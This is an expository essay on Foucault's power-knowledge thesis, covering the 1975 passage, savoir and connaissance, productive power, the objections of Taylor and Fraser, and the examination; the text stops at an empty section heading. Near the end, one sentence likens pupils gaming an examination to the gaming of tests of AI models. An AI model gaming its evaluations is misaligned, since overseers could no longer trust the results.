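# Foucault's power-knowledge thesis and how to read it

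## What Foucault claimed about power and knowledge

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French historian and philosopher who wrote about madness, medicine, prisons, sexuality and the sciences related to them. The Collège de France, a Paris institution whose professors lecture to the public, elected him in 1969, and he taught there as Professor of the History of Systems of Thought until his death. He was also an activist who helped found a group that campaigned over conditions in French prisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003), he looked for what is accidental in things that seem necessary, above all in the modern sciences of human beings, reversing Kant's search for what is necessary in things that seem accidental.

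Foucault's power-knowledge thesis is that power and knowledge are much more closely connected than most philosophers had supposed. He used the compound term *power-knowledge* (in French *pouvoir-savoir*) for power relations and bodies of knowledge studied together. In a *power relation*, some people's actions shape the possible actions of others, so a teacher or a doctor can be part of one, just as a king can. Readers disagree about how close Foucault meant the connection to be, and they usually start from the same paragraph.

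### The passage of 1975

The paragraph comes from Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*, a history of how European states stopped torturing criminals in public and began to imprison them. It appears in the opening chapter, on pages 27 and 28 of the English translation, just after Foucault has explained how he means to study power. He argues that people exercise power rather than own it, and that it runs through the whole of society instead of belonging to the state or to one class. He has also proposed, as a rule of method, to ask whether penal law and the human sciences (psychology, psychiatry, criminology and related fields) came out of a single process, instead of treating their histories as separate.

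Foucault first suggests that "perhaps" we should give up a whole tradition in which knowledge can exist "only where the power relations are suspended" and can grow only beyond the reach of power's orders, demands and interests. Perhaps we should also give up the belief that power makes people mad, so that anyone who wants to know must first renounce it. He then drops the "perhaps" and writes that we should admit that "power produces knowledge". By this he does not simply mean that power encourages knowledge that serves it or applies knowledge that is useful. The claim rests on his wider view that power does not only forbid but also produces abilities, categories, records and kinds of person. He concludes that "power and knowledge directly imply one another", which he explains by saying that there is "no power relation without the correlative constitution of a field of ...", and no knowledge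 that "does not presuppose and constitute at the same time power relations".

The two conditionals run in opposite directions. *No power without knowledge* means that wherever some people's actions shape what others can do, a field of knowledge forms along with that power relation. *No knowledge without power* means that every body of knowledge both depends on power relations and creates them.

Foucault had already given examples of power producing knowledge, and of knowledge giving power, in a lecture of 28 March 1973, which Harcourt (2023) reprints in *Readings for EHESS Graduate Seminar*. From the end of the eighteenth century, French prefects, public prosecutors and police officials had to report to their superiors on the effects of the orders they carried out. The minister of justice was soon publishing annual reports that turned this information into statistics. A law of 1838 gave psychiatrists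 power over other people by making them experts whom the authorities had to consult whenever they confined someone as mad.

Neither conditional follows from the other. Even if every tax office, barracks and asylum generates its own files and categories, number theory might neither rest on a power relation nor create one. And even if every science, number theory included, needs salaries, posts and somebody with the authority to certify results, and gives its experts some authority, there might be power relations that give rise to no field of knowledge, such as a gang's hold over the shopkeepers it extorts. A historian therefore needs separate evidence for each conditional. The asylum is a poor test case because both seem to hold there, so we can't use it to see what happens when only one does.

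*No knowledge without power* combines two claims. One is that knowledge *presupposes* power relations, or needs them beforehand, and the other is that it *constitutes* them, or brings them about. A piece of knowledge could do one without the other. A star catalogue might need a royal observatory and budget yet give nobody power over anyone. A solitary tinkerer's discovery might owe nothing to any institution and later give whoever controls it power over whole industries. Foucault asserts that all knowledge does both "at the same time".

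Foucault argues that the knower, the things to be known and the ways of knowing them are all effects of power-knowledge and of its changes over time. He therefore thinks historians should not start from a person who knows and then ask whether power has left that person free. Power-knowledge "determines the forms and possible domains of knowledge", whether that knowledge is useful to power or resists it, so the thesis covers a prisoners' pamphlet against the prison as well as the warden's register. The words "forms" and "domains" refer to the questions people can raise and the kinds of object they can study. Foucault does not say in this passage that power settles which answers are true.

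### What he was denying

Foucault's main target is the idea that knowledge and power exclude each other. He had traced the history of that idea two years earlier in the lectures "Truth and Juridical Forms", which Harcourt also reprints. There he reads Sophocles' *Oedipus the King* as a play about a ruler who knows too much. Oedipus won Thebes by solving the Sphinx's riddle on his own. As king he insists on seeing for himself, forces the last witness to speak, and so uncovers the truth that destroys him. In Foucault's account, Greek thinkers after Oedipus separated power from truth. They treated the ruler as ignorant and assigned truth to philosophers and prophets, who were in touch with eternal things, and to humble witnesses, who remembered what they had seen. Foucault says that a great Western myth began with Plato, the myth that knowledge must renounce power. He credits Nietzsche with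 starting to demolish it.

Foucault says that in the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean around 1000 BC, before the Greeks broke up this arrangement, the king and his circle held a special knowledge that they could not share with the rest of society. Knowledge and power were "exactly reciprocal, correlative, superimposed", and neither could exist without the other. This is very nearly the claim made by the two conditionals in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), but there it is not limited to particular societies at a particular date. Foucault does not explain how the Greeks could have dismantled the union of power and knowledge if the separation of the two is only a myth. Most likely, they ended one form of the union, the king's private store of secrets, and mistook this for the end of the union itself.

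Foucault also asserts more in 1975 than his denial supports. To reject the view that knowledge exists *only* where power is suspended, a historian needs just one good counterexample, some real knowledge that grew up inside an institution of power such as the police archive or the clinic. But *no knowledge without power* is a claim about *all* knowledge. A reader can accept the denial, as many do, and still think that power sometimes produces knowledge, sometimes stifles it and sometimes has nothing to do with it. Foucault doesn't argue for the stronger claim in the paragraph, so any argument for it has to come from the histories that follow.

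### Bacon's model

Another opposing view accepts that knowledge and power go together, but only in the sense that people can use knowledge to exercise power. Its slogan is "Knowledge is power", usually attributed to Francis Bacon (1561–1626), the English philosopher and statesman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "Baconian engineering model", in which knowledge is an instrument of power although the two exist quite independently. For example, an engineer who knows what load a steel beam will bear can use that figure to build a bridge. The beam would bear the same load if nobody built anything, and the engineer could have learned the figure out of curiosity. A government may pay for the figure, hide it or falsify it, but knowing the figure is still separate from using it.

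Foucault's parenthesis about encouraging and applying knowledge is aimed at this picture. He grants that rulers pay for knowledge and use it, but denies that this is the whole connection between power and knowledge. His account of criminology shows what he thinks is missing. In his summaries of his yearly lecture courses, a series that includes *The Will to Knowledge*, he notes that as early as 1815–1830 critics were complaining that prisons manufactured criminals by throwing convicts together and sending them out marked for life. Later in the century, a "science of criminals" studied this same population as a psychological and social deviation, to which prison might be the proper response. In this case, unlike that of the steel beam, the institution had helped to make the thing that the science then described.

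The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the contrast as "in knowing we control and in controlling we know." It adds the qualification "at least for the study of human beings", but Foucault's own sentence is about knowledge in general. Whether he was entitled to generalize is one of the main questions about the thesis, and his treatment of Bacon shows why. In his summary of the 1971–72 lectures, Foucault calls Bacon "that administrator". Medieval officials had developed the inquiry, the practice of questioning witnesses and collecting evidence to establish a fact, as a way of governing. Foucault argues that from the fourteenth century on, the same procedure helped to shape the empirical sciences, and that Bacon supplied some of the theory for it. Yet in the same summary he concedes that such procedures, once they serve as scientific methods, are "detached from their relationship with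 the forms of power". If physics presupposes power only in the sense that its methods once came out of law courts, then *no knowledge without power* is a much weaker claim about physics than about psychiatry.

### Savoir and connaissance

English readers have trouble with the thesis partly because "knowledge" translates two French nouns. *Connaissance* is what a knower knows about an object. *Savoir* is the organised body of statements, categories and practices that count as knowledge in a field at a given time. A translator's note in the English edition of *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1972) gives Foucault's own definitions. Connaissance is "the relation of the subject to the object" and the formal rules of that relation. Savoir is the set of conditions that must be in place in a particular period before a given type of object can become available to connaissance and before anyone can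 formulate a given statement about it.

When a nurse learns from a thermometer that a patient has a fever, that is a piece of connaissance. The savoir includes the temperature chart, the ward round, the idea of a normal temperature and the list of diseases that a fever may indicate. No one person needs to have all of this in mind.

Commentators distinguish savoir from connaissance in slightly different ways. The translator of *The Archaeology of Knowledge* uses connaissance for a particular discipline, such as biology or economics. Karskens (2006), in *savoir*, a post to a mailing list on Foucault, accordingly describes savoir as the field that makes such positive knowledge possible. The chapter *Power/knowledge* (2010), from a handbook of Foucault's key concepts, likens savoir to the "common sense" of a time, a place and a people, a comparison that seems too loose to cover things like charts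 and case files. But all three treat savoir as the background and connaissance as what people come to know against it.

In the French text of the 1975 paragraph, as *Foucault et les Lumières* quotes it, the word for "knowledge" is savoir each time. English-speaking philosophers tend to use "knowledge" for something like a true belief that a person holds on good grounds. On that meaning, the second conditional is absurd, because it implies that nobody could know that it is raining without presupposing and constituting power relations. A castaway who sees the rain would be a counterexample. But the castaway has connaissance, and the conditional is about savoir, which is an organised field of knowledge. This makes the thesis less absurd, but it is still a strong claim about every such field. To refute it, a critic needs an entire field that does not rest on power relations or does not bring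 any about. Number theory might be one.

The distinction between *savoir* and *connaissance* does not clear up everything. In "Truth and Juridical Forms" Foucault says that a struggle for power lies behind all *savoir* and also behind all attainment of *connaissance*, so on that occasion he did extend the thought to the individual's act of knowing. Two other French words also mean more than their usual translations suggest. *Pouvoir* means "power", but it is also the ordinary verb for "to be able to", as *Power/knowledge* points out, and a French reader can hear ability in it as well as domination. *S'impliquer*, which the translator renders as "imply one another", can mean that two things involve each other as well as that one logically entails the other. The two "no … without" sentences leave room for the stronger sense, logical entailment, but do not require it.

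### From the lectures to the books

Foucault arrived at the 1975 wording in stages. In the 1960s he practised what he called archaeology, a search for the rules that limited what people in a given period could think, without their being aware of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, archaeology could show that people had once thought differently but could not explain why their thinking changed. Foucault's later method, which he called genealogy after Nietzsche, was meant to explain such changes, and it brought power into his analysis.

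According to Ewald and Harcourt (2023), in *Situation du cours*, power-knowledge appears in Foucault's course *Penal Theories and Institutions*, thirteen lectures he gave between 24 November 1971 and 8 March 1972. His summary of the course already makes two conditional claims, as part of a "working hypothesis". He writes that no knowledge forms without a system for communicating, recording, accumulating and moving it, which "is in itself a form of power", and that nobody exercises power without "the extraction, appropriation, distribution, or restraint of a knowledge". The French original, in the Collège de France's *Histoire des systèmes de pensée*, again uses *savoir* for "knowledge".

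This version is more informative than the famous one because it names a mechanism, the keeping and moving of records, that a historian can look for. It also includes "restraint", so the thesis covers a government that keeps a secret. However, Foucault claims less in 1972. He says that knowledge needs a form of power to exist, but he does not say in those two sentences that knowledge in turn creates power relations.

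Foucault adds that half in his lecture of March 1973, where he argues against Marxist accounts in which power works either by violence or by ideology, that is, by spreading ideas that hide the real state of affairs. He replies that savoir forms wherever someone exercises power, and that "every knowledge formed enables and assures the exercise of a power". He also warns, in a point many later readers overlooked, that knowledge and power are bound up with each other "not in the mode of identity" but in a specific and complex way that the historian has to show.

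*Discipline and Punish* followed in 1975 and joined the two halves of the thesis by claiming that knowledge must "presuppose and constitute" power relations. Its chief example is the *examination*, a practice of observing people, judging them against a norm and recording the result. The first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, published in 1976, turned to the sciences of sex and to how people question and watch themselves by the standards of those sciences. The knowledge that controls someone can therefore be their own as well as a doctor's or a warden's. Foucault kept revising the idea, and in 1980 he changed his vocabulary for it.

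### Three readings

Interpreters have taken the thesis in three main ways. On the *identity reading*, power and knowledge are one thing, or one reduces to the other. On the *mutual-conditioning reading*, they differ, but each is a condition of the other. On the *correlation reading*, they are linked in particular historical cases, but not by a general law. Foucault's sweeping "no … without" sentences favour mutual conditioning, his warning of March 1973 counts against identity, and his dated claim about ancient kings fits correlation best. Readers can therefore usually find a line that supports the reading they prefer.

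Foucault's own cases come mostly from courts, prisons and hospitals whose categories were settled long ago. A field whose experts and tests are still taking shape allows a different kind of check, because an observer can watch who gains authority, what they come to know, and which comes first. The study of the dangers of AI is such a field. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. *AI risk expertise* means both the recognised competence to say how dangerous AI systems are and the people and bodies that others credit with it. A *model evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do.

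## Power that produces as well as forbids

Foucault's claim that power produces knowledge depends on an unusual account of power. Most people think of power as something held by a king, a government or a boss, who lays down rules and punishes anyone who breaks them. In *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault (1978) calls this picture "juridico-discursive" because in it power works by stating a law. On this view, power can refuse, exclude, censor and set limits. It works the same way at every level, from the state down to the family, and can produce only obedience.

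Foucault thinks that this picture of power as prohibition comes from the monarchies of the Middle Ages. Kings won acceptance by presenting themselves as arbiters who could end private wars among feudal lords, and they expressed their power in the form of law. Critics in eighteenth-century France accused the crown of breaking the law, and more radical critics in the nineteenth century argued that the law was itself a way for a few people to do violence to the rest, but both groups still assumed that power ought to work through law. In political thought, Foucault writes, we have yet to "cut off the head of the king". He suggests that the picture also survives because people accept power more easily if they see it as only a limit on their desires that leaves them some freedom.

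Foucault thinks the picture of power as something that forbids suited kings fairly well, since they ruled mostly by taking things from their subjects, such as taxes, labour and, in war or on the scaffold, their lives. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he sees a different kind of power developing alongside this one from the seventeenth century on. He calls it biopower, and it manages people's health, births and habits to get more out of them.

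### The repressive hypothesis

Foucault tests his argument on sex, where power seems more than anywhere else to consist of prohibition. He uses the term "repressive hypothesis" for the familiar story that, from the seventeenth century, European societies silenced sex and confined it to the married couple's bedroom because capitalism needed people's energy for work. According to this story, we can free ourselves by speaking openly. Foucault questions whether the repression really happened, whether power in modern societies works mainly by repressing, and whether the people who denounce repression are opposing this power or are part of the same history.

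His main evidence is that talk about sex multiplied in the period that is supposed to have silenced it, and did so inside the institutions that exercised power. After the Council of Trent reformed the Catholic Church in the sixteenth century, manuals for confessors recommended more discreet questions but widened what a penitent had to tell to include thoughts, daydreams and dreams as well as acts. In the eighteenth century, governments began to study birth rates, the age of marriage and contraception. Pupils in secondary schools may have heard little about sex, but the people who planned and ran the schools thought about it constantly. The French regulations of 1809 required dormitories to be lit all night and to have partitions two metres high between the beds. Doctors, psychiatrists and courts then added their own questions and reports.

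Foucault does not deny repression. "I do not claim that sex has not been prohibited", he writes, nor does he claim that there was less prohibition than before. He accepts that the rules about who could mention sex, and to whom, probably became stricter. But he rejects the idea that prohibition is the basic fact from which a historian can explain everything else.

Foucault also considers the objection that institutions would not have had to work so hard to make people talk unless a strong taboo was holding them back. He answers that the idea of sex as a secret was one of the things that made people want to talk about it. That is plausible for confession, where priests treated desire as something hidden that the penitent had to uncover. But the answer lets him count both silence and speech in his favour, so it can't settle the matter. He also quotes texts rather than counting them, and he concedes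 that the most detailed kind of confession could have reached only a tiny elite. His evidence is enough to show that power did not only silence people, but not how much more talk there was or how far it reached.

### What power produces

In his histories, Foucault argues that power produces abilities, categories, records, kinds of person and pleasures, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

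Power is most clearly productive when it gives people new abilities. Military drill broke a soldier's movements into small steps and recombined them, so that he could do more and was easier to command. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault says that this sort of discipline makes the body "more obedient as it becomes more useful", and more useful as it becomes more obedient. A ban can't teach a soldier to load a musket. Ability and obedience do not have to increase together, however. Patton (1989), in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom*, points out that some of these techniques came from monasteries, where monks used them mainly to gain mastery over their own bodies.

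Rulers had always wanted plenty of subjects. In the eighteenth century, according to Foucault, governments began to see their subjects through the category of "population". A population had its own birth and death rates, life expectancy, illnesses and diet, which governments could measure and try to change.

To show how power produces records, Foucault tells the story of Jouy, a farm labourer he describes as simple-minded. In 1867 the parents of a young girl in the village of Lapcourt, in Lorraine, reported Jouy for sexual contact with her. The judge handed him over to a doctor and then to two other experts, who measured his skull, questioned him about his thoughts and habits, and published their report. The authorities cleared him of any crime but shut him in a hospital for the rest of his life. Foucault calls the original incident petty and ignores what it meant for the girl, which is a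 serious fault in his account. Still, the case shows how a prohibition could lead to a medical file. Foucault adds that at about that time the village schoolmaster was almost certainly teaching the children not to talk about such things, even as doctors were writing about them.

His best-known example of a new kind of person is the homosexual. Older laws treated sodomy as a class of forbidden acts that anyone might commit. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists described a type of person whose childhood, character and body all showed his sexuality. Foucault dates the category to an 1870 article by the German psychiatrist Carl Westphal. He doesn't deny that people desired their own sex before then. Patton explains the idea using the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that people always act under some description of what they are doing, so new descriptions make new ways of acting possible. Nobody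 could set out to live as a homosexual, or to hide being one, until the category existed. But in this example psychiatrists' knowledge produced much of the result, and it is hard to say how much to credit to their power.

The case that power produces pleasures is the weakest. Foucault's example is *My Secret Life*, an anonymous Englishman's eleven-volume record of his sexual adventures. He compares the author's determination to leave nothing out with the confessors' instruction to tell everything, and notes that writing and rereading the book increased the author's pleasure. The resemblance is striking, but it does not show that the author's determination came from the practice of confession.

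### Action upon the actions of others

Foucault gave his clearest definition of power some years after these histories, in *The Subject and Power* (Foucault, 1983), an essay he wrote in 1982. He defines a power relation as a way of acting on other people's actions, including actions they have not yet taken. Someone who exercises power may tempt people, make one course easier and another harder, or, at the extreme, forbid something outright. Prohibition is therefore one of several ways to exercise power. Foucault compares power with "government" in its sixteenth-century sense, which covered governing children, souls, families and the sick as well as states.

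Foucault distinguishes power relations from capacity, communication, violence and consent. *Capacity* is a person's ability to use, change or destroy objects. *Communication* passes on information through language or other signs. *Violence* acts directly on a body or a thing and closes off every possibility, whereas a person subject to power can still respond in more than one way. Power also differs from *consent*, although people may have agreed to a power relation and may go on agreeing to it. In practice all of these overlap. A school develops pupils' capacities, communicates with them through lessons and questions, and exercises power over them through supervision, rewards and a hierarchy of ranks.

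*Power, Moral Values, and the Intellectual* (Foucault and Bess, 1988) illustrates these distinctions with examples from an interview that Michael Bess, then a graduate student in history at Berkeley, recorded with Foucault in San Francisco on 3 November 1980. Foucault told Bess that throwing the tape recorder on the ground would, by itself, only use a physical capacity. The same throw would be an exercise of power if he did it to anger or intimidate Bess, or to stop him from repeating what Foucault had said, because he would be trying to shape Bess's behaviour. Remarking that the weather is nice is only communication. Taking Bess by the hand and forcing him to go somewhere would be the "zero-degree of power", the point at which it turns into mere physical force. Foucault says "I begin to exercise power" when he uses his age, social position or knowledge to get Bess to behave in some way while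 leaving him completely free.

The example leaves unclear whether power requires intention. Smashing the machine counts as power there because Foucault means to influence Bess. If he had knocked it off the table by accident, and Bess had taken fright and left out half the interview, he would have changed what Bess did without trying to influence anybody. That change seems to be enough under the definition of 1982. In *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault allows that power can have aims that no individual chose, because many people's local tactics can add up to a strategy that nobody invented. Power of that kind doesn't fit an example that depends on one man's purpose. Historians who want to apply the definition have to decide whether to look for intentions or effects.

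### Why the thesis needs productive power

If power could only forbid, it could affect knowledge only by suppressing it, as when rulers ban books, keep secrets or silence witnesses. Knowledge would then grow best where power was absent, which is the traditional view that Foucault wanted to give up.

Even a simple ban can lead to knowledge, but the knowledge comes from the work of enforcing it. A government that forbids the import of brandy soon has files on smugglers, their boats and their routes, because officials watch the coast, question people, pay informers and write down what they learn. The picture of power as law leaves out these activities. The confessor, the school inspector and the doctors who examined Jouy also did much more than prohibit, although they were all enforcing prohibitions of some kind.

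However, productive power shows only that power *can* give rise to knowledge, which is not enough to prove the thesis. A sergeant may turn recruits into good marksmen without adding anything to what people know about marksmanship.

### Taylor's objection about freedom

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that there is something incoherent in this account of power. Taylor (2012), in *Foucault on freedom and truth*, an essay that first appeared in 1984, starts from the fact that Foucault's histories read as criticism, and therefore seem to imply some good that we have repressed or failed to achieve. Foucault nevertheless dismisses the hope of liberation from power. Patton, who defends Foucault, quotes Taylor's reply that power in Foucault's sense "does not make sense without at least the idea of liberation". To exercise power, Taylor argues, is to impose something on a person who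 has desires and purposes. Whatever people impose they could also remove, and removing it would leave the person freer. (Taylor and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also accuse Foucault of undermining truth, a charge that applies mainly to the identity reading.)

In his 1982 essay, Foucault says that power works "only over free subjects", by which he means people who have several possible ways to act. A slave who might run away is therefore in a power relation, while one in chains is only under physical constraint. He adds that every power relation leaves some possibility of escape or struggle, and that if the stronger party removes that possibility completely, the power relation ends.

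Patton points out that Taylor and Foucault mean different things by freedom. Taylor means the absence of interference by others, and Foucault means the ability to act in one way or another. A worker whose boss forbids her to leave early has lost some freedom in Taylor's sense but is still free in Foucault's, since she can obey, argue, sneak out or resign. Patton is right that this distinction clears Foucault of incoherence. But he also accepts that at least some uses of power reduce freedom in Taylor's sense, so it is coherent to want to be free of those uses.

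Foucault can agree with that, but he denies that there could be a society without any power relations. Taylor's argument doesn't refute this. It shows that people could remove any particular constraint, but it doesn't follow that they could remove all of them at once, just as English could not do without grammar even though any one of its rules might have been different.

Some doubt remains about whether Foucault held this view all along. Schubert observes in *Freedom as Critique* that most of Foucault's defenders use his later works, especially *The Subject and Power*, to solve a problem about freedom that the earlier ones raised. Schubert criticises these defences. Patton argues that the essay only made explicit what the earlier books had presupposed, though he admits that those books said nothing about the freedom of people subject to power. The part about resistance, at least, was not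 new, since Foucault had written in 1976 that where there is power, there is resistance.

### Fraser's objection about acceptable power

Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, accepts most of what Foucault says about how modern power works. She agrees that it is productive, that it runs through everyday practices as well as through the state and the economy, and that schools, families and medicine are therefore political matters. But she objects that he describes modern society in ominous terms, as a place of domination and subjugation, and calls on people to resist without being able to say why they should. "Why ought domination to be resisted?" she asks. If power is everywhere and every practice depends on it, the presence of power alone can't be what is wrong with a prison, so Foucault needs some way to tell acceptable power from unacceptable. Fraser suspects that he is tacitly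 relying on the liberal ideas of rights and dignity that he claims to have set aside.

Foucault's 1982 essay does not mention Fraser, but it supplies part of what she asks for. He distinguishes power relations in general from domination, a lasting structure in which one group's advantage has become more or less taken for granted. He also says that although every society has power relations, no particular ones are necessary, so questioning them is a permanent political task. These points can help people identify domination, but they do not explain what makes it wrong.

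When Bess pressed him on this in 1980, Foucault refused to give a general rule. He said people work out which uses of power they will accept through their struggles with one another, and a philosopher can no more settle this in advance than a grammarian can dictate how people should speak. Asked about a child who wants to scribble on the walls, he said he would certainly object if the child were his, and that guiding someone's behaviour can have good results. Yet earlier in the same interview he had said that we must "rise up against all forms of power". He seems to have used "power" there to mean relations that have become fixed, and elsewhere to mean any attempt to influence someone, which Fraser had good reason to find confusing.

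Freyenhagen (2026) argues in *A minimum of domination* that critics have overlooked a standard Foucault stated openly. In a January 1984 interview, Foucault said the aim should be to play games of power "with a minimum of domination". Freyenhagen reconstructs this as a two-dimensional scale of how far people can resist and how easily they can reverse the roles. Lovers who take turns leading are near one end, and Foucault's example of a wife in the eighteenth or nineteenth century is near the other. She could deceive her husband, take his money or refuse him sex, but nothing she did reversed their positions.

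This standard lets Foucault call some uses of power worse than others, so Fraser was wrong to think he could have no such standard. It also gives a sensible result for Jouy's confinement, which was for life and which he had little chance of reversing. It is less helpful for judging the parents' decision to report him, because the reason for stopping him was the harm to their daughter, not how easily he could resist. Freyenhagen suggests that restraining someone may be the lesser evil when it prevents a worse form of domination, and notes that Foucault himself thought rape should not be permitted. But applying that idea requires comparing harms, and Foucault never explained how to do that. Freyenhagen may be right that demanding a philosophical foundation takes too narrow a view of criticism, but people can ask which of two harms is worse without demanding one.

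### Does the concept cover too much?

Fraser also thinks that Foucault "calls too many different sorts of things power". In her view, he runs together two claims. The first is the historical claim that a distinctively modern kind of power trains people and puts their abilities to use instead of just holding them down. The second is about all power in every society, and Fraser thinks it may amount to little more than the observation that social practices have rules, which make some things possible by ruling others out. In this sense, a scientific journal that accepts only certain kinds of argument exercises power, and so do police officers who force a confession out of a suspect. Fraser points out that sociologists in the tradition of Max Weber already had separate words for authority, force, violence and domination.

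The 1982 definition excludes some cases, such as the slave in chains, the machine that someone smashes in private and the remark about the weather, but it still covers a great deal. Foucault says that the possibility of acting on other people's actions exists in every social relationship, and Freyenhagen accepts that the threshold for power is low. We therefore learn almost nothing about an event from being told that power was involved in it.

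Foucault would probably agree. In the same essay he says that "something called Power" does not exist, and that a study of power relations has to establish what differences of wealth, status or skill allow some people to act on others, what those people are trying to achieve, what means they use, what institutions they work through, and how carefully they have adapted their methods to the results and the costs. The explanation lies in these details. "Cause" is just as broad a word, and historians can learn a lot from being told what caused a war, though nothing from being told only that it had causes.

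Foucault's concept of power is still usable despite its breadth, but the breadth changes what the power-knowledge thesis claims. It becomes much easier to defend the claim that there is no knowledge without power. Even number theory, the likely exception, now fits, because number theorists referee one another's papers and decide whom to hire. But a claim that is true of almost any organised field does little to show what is special to psychiatry or criminology. The claim that there is no power without knowledge becomes harder to defend, because it now has to cover every relationship in which one person influences another. Foucault counts it as power when two lovers take turns at leading, but no field of knowledge forms around them. The thesis is more plausible, and more informative, when applied to particular practices in which people exercise power by finding things out about others and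 writing them down.

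## The examination, and the sciences it does not fit

Foucault's main example of such a practice is the examination, a term he uses broadly enough to include a doctor's ward round, a school inspection and a psychiatric interview. *The means of correct training*, a chapter of *Discipline and Punish* (Foucault, 1977), describes how examining spread through French hospitals, schools and barracks in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The steps he describes can be arranged as a cycle. Examiners watch people, compare them with a norm and write down the results. These notes turn each person into a "case". Averages from many cases suggest new norms, which examiners apply in the next round.

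### From the bedside to the register

In the seventeenth century, physicians came to hospitals from outside, and their inspections were among many, including religious and administrative ones. In 1661 the Hôtel-Dieu, a large public hospital in Paris, called on its physician to visit every day. From 1687 another physician was to see some of the most seriously ill patients in the afternoon. Eighteenth-century regulations fixed the hours of the visits, set a two-hour minimum, and rotated doctors so that one would come every day, "even on Easter Sunday". In 1771 the hospital appointed a resident physician.

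Regular visits let doctors follow an illness from day to day. Medicine began to rely less on the authority of old books and more on observing patients. The visits also gave doctors more say in the hospital. Foucault writes that doctors pushed the religious staff into a subordinate role, and that the category of the nurse then appeared. The religious staff were therefore the first to lose power, although patients were now observed almost constantly.

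Foucault describes judgment in most detail when he writes about schools. The Brothers of the Christian Schools, a Catholic teaching order, wanted to test their pupils every day of the week, with spelling on the first day and arithmetic on the second. They also used a monthly test to choose which pupils deserved to go before the inspector. Anyone who had failed to move up after three examinations had to sit, in full view, on the bench of the "ignorant". Teachers learned from the results how each child compared with the others, and the same results determined where the child sat and what he had to do next.

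*Normalization* is Foucault's word for judging and correcting people by their distance from a standard. He contrasts it with law, which forbids certain acts and leaves alone anyone who avoids them, whereas a norm ranks everybody. Prussian infantry regulations demanded the "greatest severity" for a soldier who had not learned to handle his rifle correctly, so lack of skill was itself an offence. At the École Militaire, a school for future officers in Paris, boys in the top class wore a silver epaulette and those in the bottom one wore brown wool. For a time there was also a "shameful" class, dressed in sackcloth. Boys moved up or down according to reports by their officers and teachers. Foucault writes that this kind of judgment "compares, differentiates, hierarchizes, homogenizes, excludes". It pushes everyone towards the same model and, by placing them on one scale, also reveals how they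 differ.

Foucault says a norm may be a minimum, an average or an ideal. An average requires counting, but a priest can decide without any figures how much catechism a ten-year-old ought to know. So not every examination derives its norms from records, and in the Brothers' schools the Church's idea of a good Christian child probably shaped the norms more than any statistics did.

Hospital staff kept notes to recognise patients, throw out people faking illness, follow the course of diseases, see which treatments worked and spot the beginnings of epidemics. The same register served the first two purposes, which are about control, and the other three, which are about medicine. Army clerks wanted to track down deserters and stop men from enlisting twice. Schools kept a register of each child's habits and progress "in piety, in catechism, in the letters".

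A person who has a file becomes a case. Lawyers had long used "case" to mean the circumstances of an act, which they considered to decide how a rule applied to it. In an examination, the case is the person, whom the examiner describes, measures and compares with others, and may then train, correct or exclude. Foucault adds that for centuries only the powerful had their lives written down in detail, and a chronicle added to a king's glory, whereas the new files were kept on children, patients, the mad and prisoners.

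In a New York Review of Books review of Foucault's interviews, Hacking gives the example of Pierre Rivière, who had killed his mother, sister and brother. In 1835 a crowd of experts gathered in a French court to theorize about Rivière, and his fate depended on which category they put him in. Hacking thinks the facts about Rivière mattered less to his fate than the possibility of thinking of him in those categories.

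Once there were many cases, officials could add them up. Doctors passed the registers round during visits and compared them at regular meetings with administrators. Hospitals sent their figures to central offices, which totalled diseases, cures and deaths for a town or even the nation. Each patient's result could change the totals, and the totals showed how unusual each patient was. Hacking's *Making up people*, an essay in the London Review of Books, gives a later example of an average becoming a norm. In 1903 two American associations of actuaries and insurance doctors defined "overweight" as weighing more than the average for insured people of the same age, height and sex. By that definition, roughly half of insured people will be overweight, however thin they are as a group. A doctor who accepts the definition has a reason to weigh the next patient, whose weight can then be added to the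 figures.

Foucault (1977), in *Panopticism*, the next chapter of the book, concedes that most of these techniques were old. Their combination was new in the eighteenth century, and it brought hospitals, then schools and later workshops to a point where knowledge and power "regularly reinforce one another in a circular process". A doctor with more control over the ward could make better observations, which gave him more reasons to intervene. Foucault thinks this made possible clinical medicine, psychiatry, child psychology, educational psychology and the scientific management of work.

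Foucault has better evidence that the examination controlled people than that it produced knowledge. Much of his evidence consists of regulations and plans, which show what administrators wanted. A rule that doctors must visit even on Easter Sunday, for example, may have been written because they were not visiting. His chapter on the examination also names no discovery about disease or learning that came from the testing. Hacking, who read the French journal of public hygiene and legal medicine that began in 1829, says a modern reader will believe very little in it except the statistics. Foucault could reply that savoir need not consist of true beliefs, but he also says the examination brought about a "thaw" in medical knowledge, which sounds like a claim about progress. Hacking adds that historians have found mistakes where Foucault generalized from French examples to all of Europe.

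### Where the cycle can break

Without records, the cycle stops early. A travelling doctor who has seen a thousand fevers may judge the next one well, and his patients may do whatever he tells them, so he has both connaissance and power. But he adds nothing to savoir, because nobody can work out averages from his memory and his knowledge is lost when he dies.

Records can also pile up without anyone having the authority to act on them. A clerk may notice that twice as many patients die in one ward as in another and have no way to get the deadlier ward closed. The early critics of the prisons were in a similar position, since the prisons carried on as before.

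The third weak point is that people can game the test, a problem that also arises in testing AI models. Foucault mentions the hospital's "shammers" and army officers who handed in fictitious information, presumably to collect pay for soldiers who did not exist. A schoolboy could game the test less noticeably by learning the catechism by heart without believing it. His teacher would record progress in piety that he had not made, but he would have sat still for hours and memorized the text. The school would have made him obey even though its record of him was wrong, so an examination can control people without producing accurate knowledge of them.

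Cheating sometimes prolongs the cycle. A hospital that discovers patients faking illness has a reason to examine everyone more closely, and an army that discovers false names has a reason to record soldiers' physical features. Foucault treats such problems as one source of the new methods of identification. He is probably right, but this makes his account hard to test. If examinations spread both when they work and when people cheat, a historian needs to find places where they shrank or disappeared, and Foucault does not look for any.

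### People who change when experts classify them

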